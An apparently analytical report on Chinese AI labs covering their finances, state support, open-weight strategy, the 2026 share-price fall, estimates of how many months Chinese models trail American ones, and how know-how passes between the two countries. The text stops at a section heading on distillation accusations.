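MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, told investors that the company aimed to run its M3.1 model for about a third of what M3 cost to run at launch. Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026) reports that he expected this to allow lower prices, bring in more users and still improve the margin. If he is right, lower running costs will pay for MiniMax's future price cuts.

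### Who covers the losses

Investors have so far covered most of the gap shown in the accounts. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share, and in July it sold new shares at HK$1,588, raising about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion). That would cover nearly seven years of adjusted losses at the first-half rate, but Zhipu intends to spend the money on training and computing, so it will not last that long.

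Moonshot publishes no accounts. Taboga cites recurring revenue of $300 million in June 2026, before K3's release, and a planned Hong Kong listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, a hundred times that revenue. Both figures come from the TechTimes article whose headline gave an impossible $3.3 trillion loss for chip stocks, so they deserve less trust than Zhipu's.

Staying near the frontier is still expensive for DeepSeek, despite its cheap training runs. The company began inside a hedge fund and is now seeking far more money than a hedge fund is likely to provide. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that in October 2026 it was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing. CNBC's sources put the round at as much as $15 billion, in line with Chinese press reports of a sum on the order of 100 billion yuan. Even $12 billion is about twelve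 times Amodei's estimate of what DeepSeek's whole chip fleet had cost by early 2025, and about two thousand times the cost of the $5.576 million training run that made the company famous.

Tencent takes part in this even though it develops its own models. It also sells cloud computing and runs huge consumer apps, so it can earn money from a good DeepSeek model in ways that DeepSeek cannot.

### What the Chinese state contributes

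Taboga, drawing partly on a 2025 study of China's AI policy by the American research organisation RAND, describes several kinds of state support. State-guided funds buy shares in AI companies, public bodies pay for computing centres, and governments issue vouchers that reduce what eligible firms pay for computing, data and access to models.

These forms of support affect prices differently. An investment fund helps a laboratory survive years of losses but does not change the cost of producing a token. A computing voucher lowers that cost. If a voucher covered half of a chip's $2 hourly rent, DeepSeek's cost per million output tokens would fall from 52 cents to 26 cents with no change in the engineering. Vouchers that customers spend on models raise demand instead, and may even let sellers charge more.

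Fairly modest support could explain the profit margins in the published accounts. Zhipu's API business spends about 75 yuan, probably nearly all of it on computing, for every 100 yuan of revenue. If public support covered a quarter of what that computing would cost at market rates, the business would only break even without the support. There is no public evidence that Zhipu receives this much, but its accounts do not rule it out.

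The most critical account of state support is a November report by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. The committees write that the leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. They regard open weights as a state strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

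The chairmen are both Republicans who want action against Chinese models, and the subtitle of the press release, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), refers to China trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Their description of official policy may well be right, since Beijing has plainly encouraged open models, but that does not show that state money explains the prices. Heavy losses are weak evidence that it does, because private investors covered OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter of 2026, which was more than thirty times Zhipu's for the whole first half.

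Taboga accepts that public support lowers the cost of capital and helps companies start and grow, but he warns against treating any particular model's price or training cost as a subsidy, because the available information makes it hard to separate engineering, strategy and state aid. They are easier to separate for R1 than he suggests, since outsiders renting hardware at market rates could run a model of the same design for a small fraction of R1's price. State aid is more likely to be in the research budgets and computing centres, where outsiders cannot measure it.

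### Why give the weights away?

A company that publishes its weights lets other hosts sell its model. For a laboratory that depends on selling access, this can reduce sales and add to the losses above. The effect is probably limited, because most customers cannot run a model like K3 themselves, and many of those who can would never have bought from a Chinese company's own servers.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the House committees' finding that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American infrastructure, where one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Alibaba therefore earned nothing from one of its best-known American users, but it probably lost no revenue either, and it can now tell other companies that Airbnb relies on Qwen.

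That kind of reputation is most valuable to companies that are little known abroad. Few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek before January 2025, and releasing an open model that anyone could test did more for its reputation than advertising could have. MiniMax, which also publishes its models, earns 61% of its revenue outside mainland China. Its foreign customers may well have tried the free weights before paying for the service, although the company's accounts don't show whether they did.

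Published work probably helps with hiring too, because researchers can judge a laboratory by what it has released and can point to that work later. Good researchers in China have plenty of alternatives. In one week in October, Peng noted both a $200 million laboratory started by a former ByteDance intern and a former Tencent engineer who was seeking money at a valuation of several hundred million dollars.

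Developers who build on a model write software for it, adapt it to new tasks and find its faults, which saves its maker work and makes the next version easier for others to adopt. Qwen has a large share of scientific papers because many researchers have chosen to build on it. Alibaba, Qwen's maker, profits most from this because it also sells cloud computing. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has argued that open source is Europe's best opportunity in AI, and wider European use of open models would also help Qwen.

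### Limits on cheap and open models

The newest licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which removes some of the freedom that open weights gave them. The House committees conclude that Chinese developers have begun to profit from their earlier generosity. Such terms could considerably change the economics of open models, because hosts push a model's price towards the cost of the chips only if they are free to sell it. A developer that can demand a fee from a large host can keep the price from falling that far.

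Collecting the fee may be hard, because adapted and renamed copies are as difficult to trace for Moonshot or Alibaba as for Congress. Large cloud providers are the most likely to pay, because they have lawyers and a reputation to protect.

Computing capacity is a tighter limit. A company that has to turn customers away, as Moonshot did when it paused new subscriptions after K3's release, gains nothing by charging less. Suppose it can serve 100 million tokens an hour, and customers want 150 million at $10 per million but only 100 million at $15. Raising the price from $10 to $15 would increase its revenue from $1,000 to $1,500 an hour, and it would no longer have to turn away a third of the demand.

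This may partly explain why Moonshot charged nearly four times as much for K3's output as for K2.6's, though K3 is also a much bigger model and must cost more to run. It may also explain why Moonshot closed subscriptions in particular, since subscribers pay a flat fee and heavy use raises the company's costs without raising its revenue. K3's price is poor evidence that Chinese laboratories sell below cost to capture the market, because a company trying to do that would have charged less and secured the chips first.

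Chinese laboratories are trying to get more chips, partly in China. American rules on chip sales are one reason. Zhipu told Yicai Global that it runs models at low cost on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips, and MiniMax expects to open a large domestic cluster soon.

### The fall in Chinese AI shares

Investors became much less generous in the autumn of 2026. By 27 October the STAR50, an index of mainland Chinese technology companies dominated by AI and chipmaking, had lost 40% in less than four months. The fall wiped out about $480 billion, according to the Reuters analysis in The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). American technology shares had fallen much less, with the Nasdaq 6% below a record set three weeks earlier.

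Reuters found no obvious trigger. Traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. Investors also worried about demand for AI and about Beijing's curbs on technology exports. Small investors dominate the market, and AI companies made up 42% of its value, so selling could spread quickly.

High prices alone may have been enough to cause the collapse. At its peak the STAR50 traded at nearly 250 times its companies' profits over the previous year, compared with about 30 for the Nasdaq 100. In the simple formula $V = E/(r-g)$, a value of 250 times profit means that the discount rate $r$ exceeds expected growth $g$ by only 0.4 percentage points. A gap of 1 point gives 100 times profit, which is about where the index stood in late October. Investors therefore only had to lower their growth forecasts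 by little more than half a point to produce a fall of that size.

The AI chipmakers Cambricon and Hygon increased their profits in a year when the laboratories that need such chips were losing hundreds of millions of dollars. Ge (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, reports that Cambricon's net profit for the first nine months rose 131.5% to about 3.7 billion yuan and Hygon's rose 45.1% to about 2.8 billion, while both companies' shares fell more than 40% from their summer highs. Wang Zhuo, a fund manager in Shanghai, told Reuters that chipmakers and other AI suppliers would end up in a price war like every other Chinese manufacturer.

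Zhipu and MiniMax, which trade in Hong Kong and are not in the STAR50, also fell. Zhipu closed at HK$1,195 on 31 August, and Yicai's *港股大模型概念走低* (2026) recorded it below HK$500 on 20 October. Competition was part of the cause. IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026) reports that both shares dropped sharply again a few days later, when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro. They had also dropped sharply when K3 came out in July.

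When share prices fall, laboratories that depend on investors pay more to raise money. Hong Hao of Lotus Asset Management expected the fall to "put a stop for many of the companies trying to get themselves listed", a group that could include Moonshot and DeepSeek. Listed companies can still sell new shares, but at lower prices. Zhipu would have had to sell more than three times as many shares at its 20 October price to raise the HK$31.4 billion it raised in July.

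## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Cheap Chinese models put pressure on American prices only while they are nearly as good as American models, and people disagree about how close they are. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the day after K3's release. flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, whose report said that China had caught up. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the same model at least four months behind, and probably six. By December no Chinese model was in the top ten of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

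Much of the disagreement among estimates comes from their different tests and different ways of converting score gaps into months. On the most consistent measures, Chinese models have usually trailed American ones by four to eight months since R1, with no lasting trend until the American lead in scores grew again in November 2026.

### Putting models on one scale

To measure a lag in months, an evaluator first has to put all the models on one scale. This is hard because developers rarely report the same benchmarks, and old benchmarks become less useful as scores approach 100%. On a set of mock AIME problems, for example, CAISI measured 97% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 100% for GPT-5.5, which gives little indication of how far apart the two models are.

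Psychologists had the same problem with students who sit different exams, and they developed item response theory to solve it. The method gives each student a level of ability and each question a level of difficulty. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. If model $i$ has capability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the chance that the model solves the task is

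$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

A model's chance of solving a task is one half when its capability equals the task's difficulty, and it rises as the model gets stronger. A computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. A model can therefore get a fair score from hard tasks alone.

CAISI based its May 2026 chart on 16 benchmarks and 35 models, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It measures capability in points, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

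The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) explains that each benchmark has two numbers, the capability a model needs to score 50% and how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the units are arbitrary. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

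### From points to months

R1's lag is hard to measure because its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (139.7) falls between those of two OpenAI models, o1-preview (135.8) and o1 (142.7). OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and Epoch dates the full o1 to 17 December. R1 followed on 20 January 2025, about four months after o1-preview and one month after o1.

R1 was therefore better than o1-preview but worse than o1, the first American model to beat it. It was 130 days (4.3 months) behind if measured from o1-preview's release and 34 days (about one month) behind if measured from o1's. American laboratories reached R1's level at some point between those releases, but nobody can observe when, because capability jumps from one release to the next. scaling01 reports both figures as a range but prefers to compare trend lines fitted to each country's models.

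R1 was 3.0 points behind o1. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, that gap is about two and a half months of progress. This estimate assumes that progress was steady.

All of these figures measure how long ago the best American models were at the level the best Chinese models have reached now, not how long Chinese models will take to reach today's American level. scaling01 estimated that K3 was about five months behind, but forecast that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it.

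### Why an eight-point gap can be four months or seven

In Epoch AI's study of open-weight models in 2026, the size of the lag depends on how it is measured. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months by this method. The average difference in score was 8 points, which is equal to a lag of 6.9 months at 14 points a year.

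Most of the difference comes from the word "significantly". ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open model outscores an earlier closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations, Epoch treats it as having caught up. A model can pass this test even if its estimated score is a few points lower. When Epoch requires the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rises from four months to six.

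Epoch's 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or six to nine months on the trend line, so a one-month difference is within the margin of error. The trend line is also smooth, while the real frontier may stay flat for months and then jump.

Six or seven months is a better estimate than four of how far the best open models trail closed ones. The four-month figure gives the open model the benefit of the doubt, so less precise scores would make the lag look shorter even if the models were the same. Epoch also compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which supports the longer estimate because OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart.

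### The main estimates

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that set a record on the ECI was American, according to Epoch. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch calculated the lag for every day and treated models scoring within one point of each other as equal. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

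An earlier Epoch study found that open models trailed closed ones by only three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025. This is less than half the Chinese lag over almost the same period, although nearly all the leading Chinese models were open. One reason is probably that some of the best open models in the early years were American, such as Meta's Llama. The study's more generous rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another may explain the rest.

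CAISI has published four evaluations of Chinese models relevant to the lag, but only two estimate the lag in overall capability as a length of time.

- **Kimi K2 Thinking.** CAISI (2025) found this November 2025 model to be the most capable from China, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test by 93% to 92%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it solved 40% to GPT-5's 74%, and it also trailed Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older.
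- **DeepSeek V4 Pro.** CAISI put it about eight months behind the American frontier in May 2026, at roughly the level of GPT-5.
- **GLM-5.2.** In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall capability is similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. Its hacking ability is similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, about four months older.
- **Kimi K3.** CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested only hacking, and gave no overall lag.

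| Source | Models | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese against best American | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open against best closed | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | about 6 months, or 4 for hacking |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on the ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
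| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on the Intelligence Index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3, by personal judgement | July 2026 | at least 4 months, probably 6 |

The two estimates from scaling01 use the same method on the same model, so the choice of index accounts for the whole difference. On the Intelligence Index, K3 ranked between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which were only weeks old. On the ECI, it ranked between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, from February and March. Agent tasks and short programming tasks made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 was very good at both. The ECI also includes subjects in which K3 was weak. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. K3 was therefore close to the frontier in the work that most customers pay for, but much further behind in mathematical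 research.

### What a gap of 2.7% means

The best-known percentage for the gap comes from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led a public leaderboard in March 2026 with 1,503 points, 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0. In February 2025, R1 had trailed o1 by 0.4%. By these figures the gap had widened, despite the "near-parity" in the headline.

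The percentages themselves mean little. The scores appear to be ratings from Arena, where people see two anonymous answers and pick the better one. As with CAISI's ratings, only the differences between scores matter. A lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, which means that people would prefer Opus 4.6's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change that 56%, but it would shrink the lead to 1.6%. Such leaderboards also measure which answers people like, and people may like two models' answers to an easy question equally well even if the models differ greatly in ability.

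Other percentages have the same problem. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the year before. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%. Falling percentages on a fixed test show that Chinese models improved faster on it, but they may also fall because the leading models are near the top of the test and have little room left to improve.

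### Has the lag shrunk since R1?

Epoch's scores provide a common measure for R1 and K3. The table covers four models, each the highest-scoring Chinese model on the ECI when it came out. The last column shows each model's gap to the best American model at the time, divided by 14 points a year.

| Model | Release | ECI score | Months since the last American record it had passed | Months since the first American model to beat it | Months by trend line |
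|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

R1 was closer to the American frontier than K3 was by all of these measures. The lag fell sharply from 14 months in May 2024 to its level at R1's release. It then grew to about seven months in late 2025 and shrank to about five with K3. The scores are uncertain by about two points either way, equivalent to nearly two months, so the small changes between rows may not be real. The evidence best supports a lag that has stayed between four and eight months since early 2025.

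K2 Thinking's row also shows how a trend line can mislead. American models gained only about 3 points between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 Pro in October, half the usual pace. K2 Thinking was therefore only a few points behind, even though American models had passed its level long before.

Measuring the lag on release dates also shows Chinese models at their best, since the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. Just before K3 came out, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, whose score American models had passed about seven months earlier. K3 cut the lag to less than five months. Comparing the lag in the first and second halves of July could therefore make a single release look like a dramatic change in the race.

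UK AISI's figures suggest that the gap has narrowed modestly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the institute estimated open models were six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and four to seven months behind in a later analysis.

The lag in months has recently been stable, but the difference in ability may be growing. Mowshowitz writes that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but that "the months are denser now". If American models improve twice as fast as before, the same five-month lag represents twice as much progress.

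### Tests that developers choose

DeepSeek's own report suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were around two months old, whereas CAISI estimated the gap at eight months. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

K3's launch had the same weakness. Moonshot published results for 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and that none tested hacking, biology or work with very long texts. The results support Moonshot's claims about coding, but they don't show that K3 was better overall than Opus 4.8. American companies also choose which results to publish, so a fair comparison needs an outside evaluator.

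### Tests that nobody outside can check

Outside evaluators increasingly use private tests, because a model may have seen the questions of a public one during training. PortBench, which CAISI built, asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language and then runs hidden checks on the result. CAISI has published comparisons between PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing real software:

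| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |

The Chinese models are close to GPT-5.5 on the public test and far behind on the private one. Epoch also notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. But Opus 4.8 drops by 26 points too, nearly as much as V4 Pro, so PortBench may be a harder test of a different skill. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because CAISI has not published the tasks.

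CAISI, as an American government agency, also has an interest in American models doing well. The best evidence against bias is that Epoch, a private research group, gets similar results from its own index, the ECI. V4 Pro scores 149.2 on it, close to the 150.0 of GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. For GLM-5.2, Epoch's scores imply a lag of about seven to eight months, so CAISI's estimate of six months, if anything, favored the Chinese model.

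Eight months may overstate China's lag in April 2026. V4 Pro was the best Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, but on the ECI it was behind Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier. K2.6 trailed American models by five or six months.

### Long tasks and hacking

Chinese models do worst at long jobs that a model must carry out on its own. In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. K3 was still well behind ten months later. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests:

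- **ExploitBench** gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asks it to build attacks. The most serious kind lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved this, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
- **The Last Ones** is a simulated company network, with an attack of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models had done so in six or seven.

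These results don't justify adding many months to the estimates, because a large gap in scores can correspond to a short gap in time when the leading models are improving quickly. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%, yet CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of an American model only four months older. The comparison also overstates the American models' advantage for ordinary customers, because the evaluators switched off the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block hacking requests in the public versions.

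Test conditions can also make Chinese models look weaker or stronger than they are. CAISI gives every model the same simple agent software and a fixed budget of tokens, which makes the comparison fair but may hurt a model that needs to write more to reach the same answer. Mowshowitz expects K3 to do worse in practice than in its published tests, because Moonshot ran it at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Fable 5 or Sol uses in similar tests.

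### American models that nobody can buy

Every estimate here counts from a model's release, but laboratories finish models earlier, and leading American laboratories sometimes hold back their best models for months. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1's release, but did not release o3 until April 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking came within a point of o3 in November 2025, almost seven months after o3's release and more than ten months after its announcement. The version OpenAI announced may have differed from the one it released.

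Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company did not put Fable 5, a model of similar strength, on general sale until June. scaling01 argues that this gap does not affect K3's lag, because K3 was not close to either model. Once a Chinese model reaches their level, its lag could be three and a half months longer if measured from February instead of June.

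Chinese laboratories also finish their models some time before releasing them, so only the difference between the two countries' delays distorts the estimates. American laboratories spend longer on safety testing, so the estimates probably understate their lead. scaling01 guesses that the difference adds about a month to the lag.

### November and December 2026

In the new version of the Intelligence Index, from 27 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the leader by 12 points. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) explains that tests with private questions or answers rose from 45% to 60% of the index, and four complex agent tasks now make up 55%. On a new test of independent research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, and most open models under 10%.

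Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then released new models in November, and Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score from 58 to 65. The best Chinese score rose only from 46 to 47, when MiniMax released M4 on 3 December. By 8 December the gap was 18 points. The ten highest-scoring models all came from the three American companies, and the tenth scored 51. M4 ranked 12th and K3.1 Pro 13th.

Huxiu contrasts the 18-point gap with a gap of only four in January, but the January figure comes from an older version of the index. The increase from 12 to 18 is real, because both figures come from the same version. The gap is harder to convert into months, because matching it to earlier American models would require their scores on the new tests. A trend line would have to be based on the leader's gain of seven points in six weeks, and at that pace 18 points would take less than four months. Ahmed (2026), in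 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months.

M4 scored 47 points, the same as K3.1 Pro at its highest setting, but the two have different strengths. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reports that M4 scored 33% on a test of changes to large software projects, compared with 25% for K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro led by 68% to 56% on command-line work. M4 cost less than half as much, at $1.74 per task against $3.68. GPT-6.2 Sol, a mid-range American model, was cheaper than both at $1.01 per task and scored 57.

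It is unclear whether MiniMax M4 counts as an open model. *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (有机大橘子, 2026) ranks it joint first among open models, behind 11 closed ones, but Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* lists it as proprietary. 有机大橘子 had heard that other Chinese developers had put off their next releases until January. If so, the best Chinese score would stay at 47 for the rest of the year.

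## How know-how passes between the two countries

American companies keep the weights and training methods of their best models secret, yet Chinese laboratories have usually matched them within four to eight months. Chinese laboratories learn from American work through several channels, and American companies learn from Chinese work through most of the same ones.

| Channel | What it carries | Speed | Evidence |
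|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Methods, and sometimes a list of what failed | Days to weeks after publication | Strong, because others can repeat the work |
| Downloadable weights | A finished ability, but not how to produce it | Same day | Strong when a developer names the model it started from |
| People who change jobs | Practical experience that nobody writes down | Months to years | Weak, because only their job histories are public |
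| Knowing that something works | Which idea deserves the chips | Weeks | Circumstantial |
| Distillation | Samples of a stronger model's behaviour | Days to collect, longer to train on | Mostly accusations by competitors and governments |

### How reasoning models spread

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length, and that its scores rose with more training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the training problems, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

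Rivals could not copy the method from this, but they learned that a working method existed. That knowledge is valuable to a laboratory with few chips, which has to choose among many ideas, most of which fail. Earlier attempts at similar training had gone badly, but after September 2024 a laboratory could spend heavily on reinforcement learning with much less fear of wasting the money.

DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's o1-preview, and Alibaba followed about a week later. Neither company could have built its model from scratch in that time. DeepSeek had published the core of R1's training method in February 2024. OpenAI's announcement probably persuaded both companies to put more people and chips into work they had already begun, but this is only an inference from the dates.

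In January 2025 DeepSeek published a working method, reinforcement learning on a strong base model. It also reported that it had tried two other ideas without success, scoring each step of the reasoning separately and searching through possible next steps as game-playing programs do. Many outsiders had guessed that OpenAI's o1 depended on one of these, so publishing the failures saved other researchers a good deal of time. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

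The Hong Kong group that doubled a small model's AIME score needed only five days. Mercer and colleagues report that the group used the older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, instead of DeepSeek's version. The model's score on MATH, an easier set of competition problems, also rose, from 52.4% to 77.2%. These gains suggest that the choice of algorithm mattered less than the rest of the training method. At about the same time, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, spent about $30 on computing to train a still smaller model to check and revise its own work on a number puzzle.

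Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, started a project to rebuild the parts of R1 that DeepSeek had not shared, including the training data and code. Within three weeks of R1's release, the project had published R1's solutions to 220,000 mathematics problems for anyone to train models on.

DeepSeek finished R1 130 days after o1-preview came out, without a published method to follow. The Hong Kong group had a published method and took five days, though its model could do only mathematics and scored less than half as high as R1 on AIME. The method spread in days, but matching R1 also required a base model as good as V3, which nobody could build in a month.

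### Papers and people

DeepSeek built R1 on ideas from American papers. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017, and OpenAI researchers published proximal policy optimization the same year. The leading American laboratories now publish much less about how they train their models, so Chinese developers learn less from American papers than they once did.

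Ideas can also return to the country they came from. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, published a training procedure called Muon in late 2024. It changes how a model's weights are adjusted at each step, and he had tested it on small models. In February 2025 Moonshot published changes that made it work on large ones, and reported that it needed about half as much computing as the usual procedure. Moonshot then used a version of it to train Kimi K2. The American start-up Arcee later trained its largest model, Trinity Large, with Muon.

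People who move between the two countries bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as the early signs that a long training run is about to fail. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and did research at Google. Tencent's chief scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI. More people move from China to the United States than the other way. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that in 2022 slightly more of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China than in the United States.

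Nobody can measure how much know-how these people took with them, but DeepSeek's success did not depend much on returning emigrants. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had any experience in the United States.

### Chinese work in American products

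Model weights spread fastest, because a file is available everywhere on the day its developer publishes it. They once moved mainly from the United States to China. The Chinese company 01.AI, for example, based its first Yi models on the design of Meta's Llama. Now they move mostly the other way, because the strongest American models are closed and the strongest open ones are Chinese.

Cursor's coding model, built on Kimi K2.5, is the best-known American model based on a Chinese one. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors would block. Prime Intellect, a start-up in San Francisco, made its INTELLECT-3 model by further training Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air.

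American companies also train on the outputs of Chinese models. Nvidia used answers from R1 to train its Llama Nemotron models to reason, which R1's licence allows. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was using several companies' open models, including Alibaba's Qwen, to help train a new model.

DeepSeek's training method also spread. Hugging Face added it to its widely used training software, and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle switched from the standard method to DeepSeek's in February 2025 for a new version of its Tülu model. These cases are easy to document because the organisations publish their work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how they train their best models, so outsiders don't know whether they use DeepSeek's methods, though their researchers have almost certainly read about them.

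### What distillation transfers

In the simplest kind of distillation, a laboratory gives problems to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model to reproduce the answers. The student learns how the teacher sets out a solution, which steps it tries and when it uses a tool. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

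A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning by grading the student model's answers where no program can check them, and by writing large numbers of new practice tasks. In both cases the student still learns from its own attempts, so it is not simply a copy of the teacher.

Distillation can work with little data. In early 2025 a team led by researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington collected 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers written by one of Google's Gemini models. They trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on these for 26 minutes on 16 chips. The resulting model scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, against 44.6% for o1-preview. DeepSeek used far more data, about 800,000 examples, to distill R1 into smaller models, including the one based on Llama.

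Distillation works only if the student model is already capable. Qwen's earlier training had covered a great deal of mathematics, and its 26 minutes of training on the examples mostly taught it to apply that mathematics in longer answers. Distillation does not transfer the teacher's weights, the chips needed to serve customers or the engineering that makes a model cheap to run. It also supplies far too little text to build a base model. American agencies say that Chinese companies extracted "billions of tokens", but even 100 billion would be less than 1% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3.

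### The accusations and the replies

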